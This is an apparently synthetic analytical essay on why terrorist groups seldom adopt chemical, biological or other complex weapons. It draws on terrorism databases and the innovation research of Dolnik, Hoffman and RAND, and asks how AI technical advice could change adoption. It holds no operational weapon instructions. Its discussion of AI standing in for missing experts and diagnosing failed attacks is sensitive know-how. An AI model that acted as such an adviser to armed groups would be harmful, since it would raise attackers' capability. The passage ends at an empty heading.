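# Why Terrorist Groups Rarely Adopt Complex Weapons, and What AI Assistance Would Change

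## What weapons do terrorist groups use, and what needs explaining?

Armed groups (organised non-state actors that use violence for political ends) have attacked mainly with bombs and guns for as long as researchers have kept systematic records. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons account for less than one percent of known attacks, although general information about them has been public for decades. Terrorism researchers have proposed several explanations. Some depend on technical expertise being scarce and others do not, so this old academic question has gained some practical urgency now that AI systems can answer technical questions.

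### Half a century of attacks

Most of the statistics come from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) built at the University of Maryland. It holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, coded from news reports and other open sources. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines a terrorist attack as the use or threat of illegal violence by a non-state actor to frighten or coerce people for a political, economic, religious or social end.

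*Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorted 168,003 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019 by weapon, after excluding ambiguous cases. Explosives made up 48.78 percent, firearms 26.77 percent, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons 0.2 percent. The remaining quarter or so involved incendiary weapons, blades and other melee weapons, vehicles, sabotage equipment, or weapons the coders could not identify. Explosives and firearms together caused 67.1 percent of the deaths and 79.3 percent of the non-fatal injuries. Attacks killed 2.14 people on average, but the standard deviation was 10.2, so a small number of very deadly attacks raise that average.

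The mix of weapons varies by region. Tessler and colleagues examined 2,817 attacks from 2002 to 2016 in Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017). Explosives again accounted for 49 percent, followed by arson at 36 percent and firearms at only 9.2 percent. Because 85.3 percent of the attacks took place in Western Europe, the figures mostly describe that region. In the parts of Africa now worst affected by terrorism, attackers rely mainly on ageing conventional weapons and improvised explosive devices (IEDs, bombs not made by a regular arms manufacturer), according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025).

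Firearms are the most common weapon in more recent data. HSToday's *Strategic Lethality* uses figures from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center, a separate data project that recorded 58,898 incidents between 2018 and 2024 and found firearms in 44 percent of them. The two projects use different sources and rules, and START warns against comparing the GTD directly with other collections, so this doesn't establish a worldwide move from bombs to guns. The average death toll has hardly changed. In 2024, there were 18,987 deaths in 8,612 incidents, or 2.2 per incident.

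Most recorded CBRN attacks have used chemical weapons. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports 390 CBRN incidents in the GTD from 1970 to 2018, of which 347 were chemical, 31 biological, 12 radiological and none nuclear. These incidents killed 930 people and injured 14,167. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo caused 5,500 of the injuries in its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway. Biological attacks killed nine people, and radiological attacks killed none.

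That comes to about 2.4 deaths per CBRN incident, barely more than the average for all terrorist attacks. This figure is uncertain. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives a similar number of chemical incidents, 353, but only 44 deaths, compared with 921 in the count by Tin, Granholm and colleagues. These death counts differ so much that casualty averages for chemical attacks deserve little weight. Still, the typical chemical attack was not a mass killing by either count. CBRN weapons are reputed to be more destructive because of what they could do if used competently, and because a few attacks injured very large numbers of people.

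### What the databases leave out

The GTD's data end in 2020 because START lost its funding for data collection after gathering part of the material for 2021, as START's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. START has since lost federal grants worth about 40 percent of its annual budget and plans to charge for data, according to its *Letter from the Director*, written in the consortium's twentieth year. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a widely cited annual ranking, instead uses a database from the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly that begins in 2007.

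The GTD also has gaps and inconsistencies in the years it covers. The year 1993 is missing because its index cards were lost before START received the collection. Changes in collection methods in 1998, 2008 and 2012 may explain part of the rise or fall in attacks around those dates. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* adds that a database built on media reports is less likely to include attacks that failed, killed few people or took place in remote areas. These problems make trends over time hard to interpret, but they probably matter less for the ranking of weapons, because explosives and firearms are so far ahead.

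The GTD's threshold for inclusion is a more serious problem for studying weapon choice. The database counts an event only once the attackers are "out the door", in the codebook's phrase. It excludes planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies, so a group could spend years working on a chemical weapon and give up, and the GTD would have no record of the effort.

START's CBRN database fills part of this gap. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events involving non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 stopped earlier, because the plotters abandoned them or the authorities stepped in. Of the 199 events with an Islamist motive, 70 reached the stage of an attack, compared with 28 of 41 left-wing events and 2 of 22 right-wing ones. Binder suggests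 that researchers may learn more about terrorist capabilities from abandoned and failed plots than from successful attacks. But this database also relies on public sources, so it is unlikely to include a project that ended with no arrest or publicity.

The general ranking holds even when foiled plots are counted, at least in the United States. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* covers the weapons that attackers used or meant to use in 1,306 events between January 2023 and July 2024. Firearms were the most common, and CBRN weapons were near the bottom, behind vehicles and blunt objects. Guns are unusually easy to obtain in the United States, and the brief covers targeted violence as well as terrorism, so the result may not carry over to other countries.

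### Innovation, adoption and two kinds of knowledge

Research on why terrorist groups change their weapons usually goes under the heading of terrorist innovation. The most widely used definition comes from the terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik. In *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006), he defines innovation as "the introduction of a new method or technology" or the improvement of a capability the group already has. The method or technology only has to be new to the group. Scholars of conventional armed forces tend to reserve the word for things that are new to the world, but Dolnik observed that hardly any terrorist technique would meet that standard, since groups mostly copy or adapt what armies and others already have.

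The definition covers both incremental innovation, which improves a familiar kind of weapon, such as by making bombs more reliable, and radical innovation, which means adopting a different kind, such as chemical weapons. Dolnik found in a survey of terrorist methods that the main advances had been incremental, and came to the same conclusion a decade later in *Terrorist Innovation* (2016). Groups differ enormously, however. Aum Shinrikyo tried to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even lasers, whereas the Greek left-wing group 17 November relied on the same pistol throughout its 27 years.

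Adoption is narrower than innovation, because a group adopts a method only when it starts regularly using something that already exists elsewhere. A single attack with an unfamiliar weapon would be an innovation but not yet an adoption. The Council of Europe, following work by Gill and colleagues, also distinguishes thinking of a solution, which it calls creativity, from putting it into effect, which it calls innovation. Putting a solution into effect can be the harder task, and it is the one that counter-terrorism can most easily disrupt.

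A group needs two kinds of knowledge to carry out an idea. Explicit knowledge is know-how that people can pass on through text, drawings or answers to questions. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from practice or a teacher, and written instructions do not fully convey it. Baking bread takes both. A beginner can follow every line of a recipe and still bake a dense loaf, because no recipe quite conveys how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. A friend who bakes can help over the telephone by asking what the dough looks like and suggesting what went wrong, but some of the skill comes only from baking more loaves. An AI system that answers questions is more like the friend than the recipe, and experiments are needed to find out how far such help can make up for missing tacit knowledge.

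### The puzzle and five possible answers

When Dolnik wrote in 2006, many authors believed that the barriers to CBRN terrorism were falling. The break-up of the Soviet Union had left weapons programmes poorly guarded and their scientists out of work, and the internet was spreading technical know-how. They also thought religiously motivated groups cared less about public opinion than earlier groups had. On this reasoning, CBRN attacks should have become more common.

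According to Binder, ideologically motivated CBRN events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, with interruptions in 2005 and between 2014 and 2017. There have been no more than ten in any year after 2017. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* shows chemical incidents reaching 32 in 2016 and falling to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. At least 43 percent of the attacks in Binder's data took place amid an active insurgency. The decline doesn't prove that public information made no difference, since attempts might have fallen further without it. But access to information plainly was not enough to make these weapons common.

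Dolnik asked why a group that wants to kill as many people as possible would not simply attack more often, in more places, with weapons it already has and knows to be effective. A new technology would use up scarce resources, might kill its makers and could still fail.

He found two schools of thought in the literature. One likened terrorist groups to businesses, always looking for new technology to make their attacks deadlier, but had little evidence beyond anecdotes. The other held that terrorists are conservative and innovate only in reaction to events, which fit the general record but could not explain a group like Aum Shinrikyo. In his own comparison of four groups, the best indicator of innovation was a fascination with a particular weapon or with innovation itself, though four cases are weak support for a general rule. A satisfactory explanation has to cover both the few groups that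 adopt new weapons and the many that do not, and it has to account for the rapid spread of armed drones.

Five explanations recur in the research, and they lead to different predictions about what would happen if anyone could get free expert technical advice.

Groups may prefer proven tactics, a view most often associated with the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman. If so, AI assistance would change little as long as guns and bombs work. Groups would use it to get better at what they already do, and would switch methods only after a countermeasure made the familiar one ineffective.

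Another explanation is that most groups lack the organisational capacity to adopt a new method, which requires money, skilled people and changes in how the group works. If this is right, AI advice would make groups that lack only expertise more capable, because it could stand in for a specialist they were unable to recruit. It would do little for a group without funds, discipline or a safe place to work.

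Failed experiments, their own or other groups', may also have discouraged groups. If earlier projects failed because of errors that a knowledgeable adviser could have spotted from a description, free advice should raise the success rate, and imitators might follow. If they failed because the groups lacked practical skill, more people would start projects, but most would still fail.

The longer a weapons project takes, the more time the police and intelligence services have to discover it. Advice that shortened the work would reduce that risk. It might also tempt more beginners to try, in which case attempts and arrests would both rise, but the number of completed attacks could rise or fall.

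Finally, groups may hold back on purpose. In the traditional view that Dolnik summarises, most terrorists want to do only enough damage to gain publicity and spread fear, because mass killing would lose them sympathy and strengthen the government's resolve to destroy them. Technical advice would not change these reasons for restraint, so groups that depend on a constituency for support, money, shelter or recruits should behave as before. Any change would appear among cults, small cells and individuals with no such supporters to lose.

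All five explanations are compatible with a CBRN share of 0.2 percent, and several may apply to the same group at once. They imply different numbers of unfinished projects, though. If the main reason is preference or deliberate restraint, few groups should begin a CBRN project. If the obstacles are capacity, failure or discovery, many should begin and few should finish. Binder's data include 309 events that never became attacks, so some groups do begin. But that is fewer than nine a year worldwide, and nobody knows how many other projects ended without an outsider hearing of them.

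## Why do most groups keep to weapons that already work?

Armed groups are cautious about weapons because they need their attacks to succeed. Hoffman (2006), in *The Modern Terrorist Mind-set*, calls this "operational conservatism" and finds it odd given the groups' radical politics. Groups keep to methods they know because they believe those methods are the most likely to work. George Habash, who founded the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), said the main point was to select targets where success was completely assured. Hoffman (2001), in *Change and Continuity in Terrorism*, had already described newer and seemingly fanatical groups as "remarkably conservative operationally" and linked their caution to the prospects for chemical and biological terrorism.

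### What a failed attack costs

When a weapon fails, a group can lose members, money and reputation. Losing members does the most harm when only one or two of them have the necessary skill. According to Dolnik, the PFLP–General Command relied on a single bomb-maker for its most spectacular operation. A single accident can also bring down a group. Police had not arrested any members of the Greek group November 17 in 27 years, but the group collapsed after a bomb went off by accident in 2002.

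According to Hoffman, reputation matters because people most fear the groups that carry out their threats. He quotes an American left-wing bomber who said in 1970 that his group wanted more than one success and hoped "to continue as long as possible". A group with that aim has reason to avoid a risky attack even when the potential gain is large. Hoffman also cites political scientist David Rapoport's estimate that at least 90 percent of terrorist organisations last less than a year, so few could expect to benefit from spending several years on an unfamiliar weapon.

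Simple weapons also attract attention, which Hoffman regards as the main way groups measure success. Sometimes even a failed attack is enough. In 1969 a West Berlin group planted a bomb in a Jewish community centre. It never exploded, but Michael Baumann, one of the planners, recalled that the story was still reported around the world. Failure may therefore do little harm to a group that mainly wants attention, but a lot of harm to one that wants to look unstoppable.

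Hoffman describes groups that feel driven to ever deadlier attacks because public attention fades as people get used to the earlier ones. This pressure could push a group towards a new weapon, but Dolnik found that groups wanting to escalate usually use the weapons they have to attack more often or to attack more kinds of target.

The attack on Mumbai in November 2008 shows how far a group can escalate in this way. Ten gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, armed with rifles, grenades and small bombs, killed 166 people over about three days while television channels around the world covered the siege live. That is more than a sixth of the 930 deaths that Tin, Granholm and colleagues counted in all CBRN attacks from 1970 to 2018. The attack required trained men who were ready to die and an organisation able to prepare and direct them, but no scientists. It was far deadlier than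 a typical attack.

Conventional attacks are also cheap. Dolnik puts al-Qaeda's most expensive operation at $400,000 to $500,000 and says none of its others cost more than $25,000. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its nerve-agent programme alone. Dolnik thinks the cult could have killed many more people if it had put the same money and dedication into simpler weapons.

### When would a complex weapon be worth the gamble?

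A short calculation makes this reasoning explicit. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a familiar kind of attack succeeds 80 percent of the time, and each success is worth 10 to the group in whatever it values, such as publicity or pressure on a government. A complex attack succeeds 5 percent of the time and is worth 100. Any failure costs 5. The expected value of each option, meaning its average result over many attempts, is:

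- familiar attack: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = 7
- complex attack: 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 5 = 0.25

The familiar attack is much the better choice, even though success with the complex one is worth ten times as much. If *p* is the complex attack's chance of success, it becomes the better choice when 100*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 7. With these values, *p* must exceed 12/105, or about 11.4 percent, so the complex attack could be worth trying even if it failed almost nine times out of ten.

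The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the invented example | Success rate above which the complex attack is better |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Failure costs nothing | 8.0% |
| A failed complex attack costs 20 | 22.5% |
| The group could carry out five familiar attacks in the time one complex attack takes | 38.1% |
| New security measures cut the familiar attack's success rate to 40% | 5.7% |
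| Better technique raises the familiar attack's success rate to 90% | 12.9% |

The largest change comes from the familiar attacks that a group gives up while it works on something new. Dolnik's question about simply attacking more often is about these lost attacks. An average also hides the risk of repeated failure. At a success rate of 12 percent, the complex attack has the higher expected value but still fails 88 times in 100. A group that could not survive several failures in a row would want much better odds.

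This caution depends partly on what the group knows how to do. An adviser who raised the complex attack's success rate from 5 to 12 percent would reverse the group's choice without changing its aims or its willingness to take risks. An AI system might be such an adviser, except where attacks fail for lack of tacit knowledge. But if advice also raised the familiar attack's success rate to 90 percent, the group would again do better to stay with that attack. Technical advice would not change how much the group values success or how much failure would hurt it.

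### Do groups really weigh costs like this?

If groups weigh the risks and benefits of weapons, their choices between guns and bombs should reflect this. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019), in *Choose Your Weapon*, tested this with data on more than 350 terrorist organisations. They reasoned that a gun exposes its user to more danger than a bomb, but is more precise and is essential for a group that wants to keep order among a population. A group with few recruits should therefore be unlikely to rely on guns. They found that both a group's goals and its size affected its choice, although militias and groups with transnational goals did not fit the theory. This supports the idea that groups weigh risks and benefits. But almost all groups use guns and bombs, so the study can't show whether groups avoid more complex weapons because they don't want them or because they can't make or use them.

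Attackers can also give up an established weapon when an easier one serves their purpose. Bombing was the preferred terrorist tactic in the United States for most of the twentieth century, with about 2,500 bombings during 18 months in 1971 and 1972, according to War on the Rocks. Mass shootings with assault-style rifles have since taken its place. Habit alone therefore cannot explain which weapons attackers choose.

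### What sets the innovators apart?

Dolnik asked why a few groups do change, comparing four groups on ten possible drivers of innovation. Aum Shinrikyo and November 17 were the extremes. The PFLP–General Command, under Ahmed Jibril, attacked airliners and used powered hang-gliders to cross the Israeli border. Riyadus-Salikhin, a Chechen group under Shamil Basayev, was known for suicide bombings and mass hostage-takings, including the Beslan school siege of 2004. Dolnik rated tactical innovation (new ways of attacking) separately from technological innovation.

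| Group | Technological innovation | Tactical innovation | Resources | Security measures against it | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Extremely high | Low | Unrivalled | Low | Advanced and "non-bloody" weapons |
| PFLP–General Command | Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Innovation itself |
| Riyadus-Salikhin | Low | Very high | Very high | High | Large hostage-takings, female suicide bombers |
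| November 17 | Very low | Low | Very low | Low | One model of pistol |

Practical need explains part of this. The PFLP–General Command and Riyadus-Salikhin both changed their methods to get around security measures. But Aum Shinrikyo faced hardly any such measures and was the most technologically inventive of the four groups. Dolnik also notes that most groups respond to tighter security by choosing easier targets.

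Resources match the level of innovation better across these four groups, but this pattern does not hold elsewhere. The Peruvian Maoist group Sendero Luminoso had $20 million to $100 million a year in the early 1990s and remained technologically conservative, while the Provisional IRA was innovative on $6 million to $10 million.

The remaining factor is attachment to a weapon, a tactic or innovation itself, which Dolnik judged the best predictor. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, was fascinated by futuristic weapons that might fulfil his apocalyptic prophecies. Jibril wanted to be the best in his field, and both men claimed to have patented inventions. When a group lacks this attachment, Dolnik expects it to respond to pressure by adjusting its existing methods, widening its range of targets or attacking more intensively.

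In terms of the invented example, attachment changes how much a group values success more than it changes the chance of success. A leader who wants to bring about the apocalypse gains little from an ordinary bombing, even a reliable one, and may pursue a complex weapon that is very unlikely to work. Expert advice would not create that wish, but it could matter a great deal to a group that already had it and kept failing.

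Attachment to a weapon has a weakness as a predictor, because November 17 was also attached to its pistol, which served as an unspoken claim of responsibility. The group had only 18 members, and Koehler-Derrick and Milton would expect a group that small to avoid guns. Dolnik accepts that conservative groups often have similar attachments, which they can satisfy without any new skill. The object of the attachment therefore matters, and a researcher who already knows which weapon a group pursued can easily find a fascination with it afterwards. To use attachment as a predictor, someone would have to record it before the group acted on it.

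Participants in a 2010 workshop organised by the Naval Postgraduate School put more weight on practical problems. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) summarises their discussion of seven cases: the PFLP's hijackings from 1968 to 1970, the Basque group ETA's killing of the Spanish prime minister in 1973, the IRA's attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, Aum's attack in Tokyo, the Oklahoma City bombing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the London bombings of 2005. The participants agreed that groups usually innovate to get round a security or political obstacle. Al-Qaeda, for example, turned to recruits who already lived in Britain because it could no longer easily send its own members abroad.

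They also agreed that most innovations combine older ones. The attacks of 11 September combined hijacking with suicide bombing, tactics that other groups had used for years. Of the seven cases, only Aum's involved a CBRN weapon. Even attacks that seemed new at the time mostly relied on familiar means, which fits Hoffman's claim.

In nearly every case, leaders had demanded, funded and justified the new method. The participants gave less weight to state sponsors, safe havens and rivalry between groups.

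The workshop cannot explain why most groups don't innovate, because somebody innovated in all seven of its cases. Rasmussen and Hafez recognise this gap and call for research on innovations that failed or that other groups never took up. The workshop also isn't a fully independent check on Dolnik, since he took part and presented the Aum case. The two accounts are compatible if practical obstacles lead to most of the incremental changes and fascination leads to the rare radical ones, but the workshop's seven cases and Dolnik's four are too few to establish that.

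A group can keep to familiar weapons even when its beliefs permit new ones. *Understanding Salafi-Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (Winter, Maher and al-Tamimi, 2021) examined thousands of internal Islamic State documents and hundreds of doctrinal texts from the wider jihadist movement, and found a generally permissive attitude towards new technology. Jihadist writers distinguish a civilisation from its material products, and they regard a phone or a weapon as neutral, whoever invented it. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen tried new ways of attacking aircraft in 2009 and 2010, but both plots still used explosives, a very old kind of weapon, and both failed.

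### Is "conservatism" an explanation or a label?

Conservatism cannot explain why groups use guns and bombs if the only evidence that they are conservative is that they use guns and bombs. In an attack database, a group that cannot make other weapons looks the same as a group that does not want to.

Dolnik asked whether November 17 kept to simple methods by choice or because it was incapable of more. Its part-time members included a beekeeper, a painter of religious icons and several plumbers, and it had little room to experiment in a crowded city. But it also had an undisputed leader, modest aims and enough arms to last more than 275 years at its usual rate of attack. Dolnik concluded that the group had limited itself by choice. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because having plenty of conventional weapons doesn't show that the members could have mastered anything else.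 The group did start using rockets after it unexpectedly acquired some in a raid, so even the most conservative of Dolnik's four groups adopted a new weapon once one was readily available.

To test whether groups are conservative about weapons, researchers need to know which options a group considered and why it rejected them. In *Adversary Group Decision-Making Regarding Choice of Attack Methods*, Knight, Keane and Murphy draw on a literature review to divide the decision into three stages before an attack: strategic direction, incubation, and planning and preparation. Factors at each stage can lead the group towards a new method or back to a conventional one. A group that prefers proven weapons should reject the alternatives early, even if one of its members has the skills to pursue them, whereas a group that lacks know-how should get further and give up during preparation. Captured documents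 and court testimony could show which happened, at least for groups that leave such records.

Researchers could also study how groups respond when their options change. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, used chlorine gas against an army camp after the loss of several arms shipments left them short of ammunition. Dolnik treats this as a case of desperation, and it suggests that a group may turn to an unconventional weapon when the familiar ones run out. Researchers could learn more about the role of know-how from a group that gains a technical expert while its guns and bombs still work as well as ever. Such a group should begin to experiment if it had been cautious because it expected to fail, but carry on as before if it simply prefers familiar weapons. Widespread access to expert advice from AI systems would put many groups in this position at once.

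## How does a group learn to use a new weapon?

When a technical expert joins an armed group, the group gains a lasting capability only if other members learn to use the expertise and would still have it after the expert's arrest. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call this organisational learning and divide it into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it among members and storing it. The model comes from research on companies, which Jackson had already applied to terrorism in *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001).

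Jackson, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *Aptitude for Destruction Volume II*, applied the model to five groups: Aum Shinrikyo, the Provisional IRA, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, the Southeast Asian jihadist group Jemaah Islamiyah, and the radical environmentalists of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. They chose these groups for their reputation for innovation, so the cases show how groups learn but not how often they fail to. RAND also counts a change as learning only if it benefits the group, so the claim that learning strengthens groups is partly true by definition. The account is more useful for identifying obstacles to learning.

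### Four steps, and how secrecy obstructs them

A group can acquire knowledge by reading, watching other groups, recruiting experts, buying weapons or experimenting. Watching others requires the fewest resources, but it reveals the results of an operation and little about the preparation. Approaching an outsider is risky for a clandestine group because the outsider may be working for the police.

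Even a willing and competent teacher may teach methods that don't suit the group. Hezbollah's state sponsors, Iran and Syria, supplied it with guided anti-tank missiles and trained its fighters to use them as a regular army would. Fighting that way left small teams open to counterattack, so Hezbollah had to work out its own way of using the missiles.

Groups also more easily absorb knowledge close to what they already know, which RAND calls absorptive capacity. The IRA's first attacks with rocket-propelled grenades were largely ineffective because its members had no experience with such weapons. Aum obtained plans for manufacturing a Russian rifle, but it had spent most of its effort on chemical and biological weapons and had little relevant experience.

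Interpretation means working out what succeeded, what failed and why. This is difficult for any organisation that changes several things at once, and an explosion destroys much of the evidence a bomb-maker would want to examine. Leaders can make it harder by punishing failed experiments, which discourages members from trying new things. Jemaah Islamiyah interpreted its results fairly well. Almost half of the 38 bombs it planted on Christmas Eve 2000 did not explode, but the group reviewed its operations and its later bombs were much more reliable. RAND found very little published evidence about how any of the five groups reached such judgements. This is a serious gap because diagnosing failures is one of the tasks a group might most want an expert adviser to help with.

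Members of a group must communicate to share what they know, and the authorities can intercept their communications. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, recalled that members discussed the mistakes that had led to arrests when the organisation was small, but did so less as it grew and split into compartments. The IRA also divided itself into cells for security, but RAND describes the change as incomplete because people still moved between cells to pass on certain skills. The IRA and Hezbollah created specialist units, whose members could learn from one another without spreading what they knew through the whole organisation.

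How a group stores its knowledge determines whether a capability outlasts the people who developed it. An IRA unit in South Armagh, whose members worked together for many years, made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than the group's other units. But a group that relies on its members' memories can lose knowledge suddenly. One arrest disrupted the IRA's attempt to build an anti-aircraft missile, although its mortars kept improving while its director of engineering was in prison. A group can protect against such losses by keeping written records, which help the police if found, or by training several people. After Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, a leading Hamas bomb-maker, the group trained more bomb-makers and dispersed them.

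Suicide attacks are an extreme case because the person with the most direct experience of the operation dies. *Under the Hood* (2022) uses internal documents and interviews from Mosul and Baghdad to study how Islamic State learned from its suicide vehicle attacks between 2014 and 2017. The group collected information from these attacks and used it to change later designs. It could do this because the organisation behind the attackers survived each attack.

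### Learning from other groups

A group can save time by learning from another that has already made the mistakes. Jemaah Islamiyah learned about explosives through its ties with al-Qaeda, which had sent members to study with Hezbollah in the early 1990s. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, a 2007 RAND study by Cragin, Chalk, Daly and Jackson, examined how 11 groups in Mindanao in the southern Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza, and southwestern Colombia tried to exchange technology and knowledge. It treats these partnerships as both a source of innovation and a weakness that governments can exploit.

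When one group teaches another to use a weapon, the two need a relationship as well as information. According to RAND's earlier work, knowledge passes less easily between organisations whose goals or cultures differ. Skills that require demonstration also require teachers and students to meet, and the authorities may notice them when they do. An AI system could answer a group's questions without a partnership, but it could not correct a trainee's physical mistakes in person.

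### What written instructions leave out

The political scientist Michael Kenney draws a similar distinction with two Greek words. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge of the kind found in manuals, while *mētis* is practical cunning, or knowing from experience how to act in a particular situation. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney argues that militants can share a good deal of *techne* online but that the internet is much less useful for sharing *mētis*. He suggests this is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and other Islamist groups had not made more use of online training.

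The distinction resembles the one between explicit and tacit knowledge, but the concept of *mētis* emphasizes judgement under changing conditions more. Someone might have the manual skill to assemble a weapon but be unable to adjust when a plan goes wrong.

The NIJ Journal's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) reports that the militants Kenney studied during five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain gained technical knowledge from manuals and sometimes from experienced instructors in training camps. Education was a poor substitute for experience, and the article gives the example of the medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007.

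Aum's biological weapons programme, which RAND considers largely a failure, also relied heavily on written knowledge. The cult collected scientific literature but, according to RAND, did not seek out people with practical experience of such weapons, even though it had extensive contacts in Russia. RAND thinks such people could have improved the programme's chances considerably, though Aum may have had other problems that no adviser could have solved.

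Written instructions have worked better for simpler attacks. The radical environmentalists had no central command to train recruits, so they published manuals that anyone could follow. They also kept mainly to vandalism, arson and other methods that require very little tacit knowledge. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people, is a more serious counterexample. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that the two brothers responsible used instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. A manual can therefore be enough for a deadly attack with a fairly simple weapon. But we can't judge from this case how reliable such instructions are, because nobody knows how many other readers tried them and failed, or gave up unnoticed.

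### The adoption curve

RAND's model describes what happens inside a group. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, describe what outsiders see as armed groups take up a new technology. They divide this "adoption curve" into four phases:

1. **Early adoption.** A group tries the technology, and its first attempts perform poorly.
2. **Iteration.** Companies improve the technology for ordinary customers, which also helps the group. Its results remain inconsistent, often with prominent setbacks.
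3. **Breakthrough.** The group's success rate rises significantly.
4. **Competition.** Companies, governments and others develop countermeasures, and each side adapts to the other. The outcome is uncertain.

One of their two examples is the use of social media to direct attackers from a distance. In the early adoption phase, Anwar al-Awlaki, a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, posted sermons online that inspired many plots, but he did not use social media to coordinate attacks. Islamic State later assigned "virtual plotters" to guide individual sympathisers. The first to become widely known was Junaid Hussain, a former hacker from Britain. The authorities arrested almost all the people he directed. One of his main mistakes was contacting them so often by Twitter direct message, which could attract the authorities' attention. His successors had better security, and in March 2016 a team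 that had coordinated with a planner in Syria killed more than 30 people in Brussels. Social media companies stepped up their removal of the group's material that year, and by 2020 they and the authorities had greatly disrupted its online activity.

Drones are the other example. Aum experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter in 1994, but it crashed. Islamic State first successfully used a drone as a weapon in 2016, after cheap, easy-to-fly models came on the market. In 2020, Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors thought that armed groups still had the advantage over those trying to stop drone attacks.

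### Why early failures mislead

The arrests alone were a poor measure of Hussain's success. He was recruiting attackers at an unprecedented pace, and Islamic State needed only to fix the security problem to make his method much more dangerous. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues compare attempts like his to the unfinished products that start-up companies release to learn from their customers. They warn against dismissing the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, just because the attacker's home-made guns jammed.

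One failed attempt is weak evidence of whether a group will eventually master a technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups try a technology and 20 will eventually master it. Of those 20, 18 fail at first, and so do all of the other 80. A group's chance of eventual success is 20 percent before its first attempt and 18/98, or about 18 percent, after a failed one. A botched attack is not a sign of a coming breakthrough either, since 80 of the 98 groups that fail at first never succeed. An observer can learn more from what the group does next. A group that investigates the failure and tries again with a changed method is a greater concern than one that repeats the same method or gives up.

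The adoption curve doesn't show how likely a breakthrough is, because both of its examples reached one. The drone example also combines separate attempts, spread over more than twenty years, by Aum, a lone plotter in the United States and Islamic State, with little sign that they learned from one another. Much of the progress between 1994 and 2016 came from manufacturers, who made drones that beginners could fly. The curve may therefore fit consumer technology well but be a poor guide to chemical or biological weapons, which no company is making easier for the public to use.

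### Which steps need more than good answers?

RAND's four processes can be used to separate the parts of learning that an adviser able to answer any technical question could help with from the parts that require people, places or repetition. RAND did not consider the effect of such an adviser.

| Step | What good answers could provide | What the group would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Technical explanations and corrections to misunderstandings | Equipment, and practice in using it |
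| Interpreting | Possible reasons for a failure | Trials, and accurate reports of what happened |
| Distributing | Instruction for each member without a shared teacher | Time and a safe place for each member to practise |
| Storing | Explanations that remain available after an arrest | Experienced members, or replacements who have practised |

An AI assistant that only answers questions would be most useful as a replacement for manuals and some specialists. It could also help a group interpret its results, because unlike a document, it can respond to a description of what went wrong. But an adviser given a vague or mistaken description may diagnose the wrong fault, and the group would have to run another trial to find out.

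The case studies suggest that the chance to practise matters a great deal. The IRA and Hezbollah attacked frequently over many years, so they had many more chances to make small improvements than Jemaah Islamiyah or Aum did. RAND also saw a possible divide between groups with enough of a safe haven to experiment and groups without one. A safe haven was not sufficient, however, since Aum had space and money and its biological programme still failed.

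The virtual plotters complicate this division because they gave, by text message, some of the help that once required a meeting. In July 2016, a handler in contact with a would-be suicide bomber in Germany talked him through his doubts and suggested another target when he hesitated. The bomber wounded 15 people and killed only himself. Kenney mainly studied what militants could learn from online material, but a live adviser, unlike a manual, can respond to circumstances. A conversation may therefore convey some of what Kenney called *mētis*, even if it does not convey physical skill.

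Technology can also reduce the skill a group has to learn. RAND noted in 2005 that new infantry weapons were beginning to make calculations that had previously required a trained marksman. When a manufacturer builds expertise into a product, the buyer needs less practice and advice, although the product may cost more and require specialised maintenance.

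## Does organisational capacity decide who adopts a new method?

A group may have money, weapons and committed members and still fail to adopt a new method, because using it would mean changing how the group recruits, trains and makes decisions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed this idea into adoption capacity theory and tested it on suicide bombing in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). Suicide bombing is a useful test because it costs little and has been in the news since the early 1980s. Most groups active since then must have known about it and could have afforded it, yet most never used it.

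### Cheap to buy, hard to absorb

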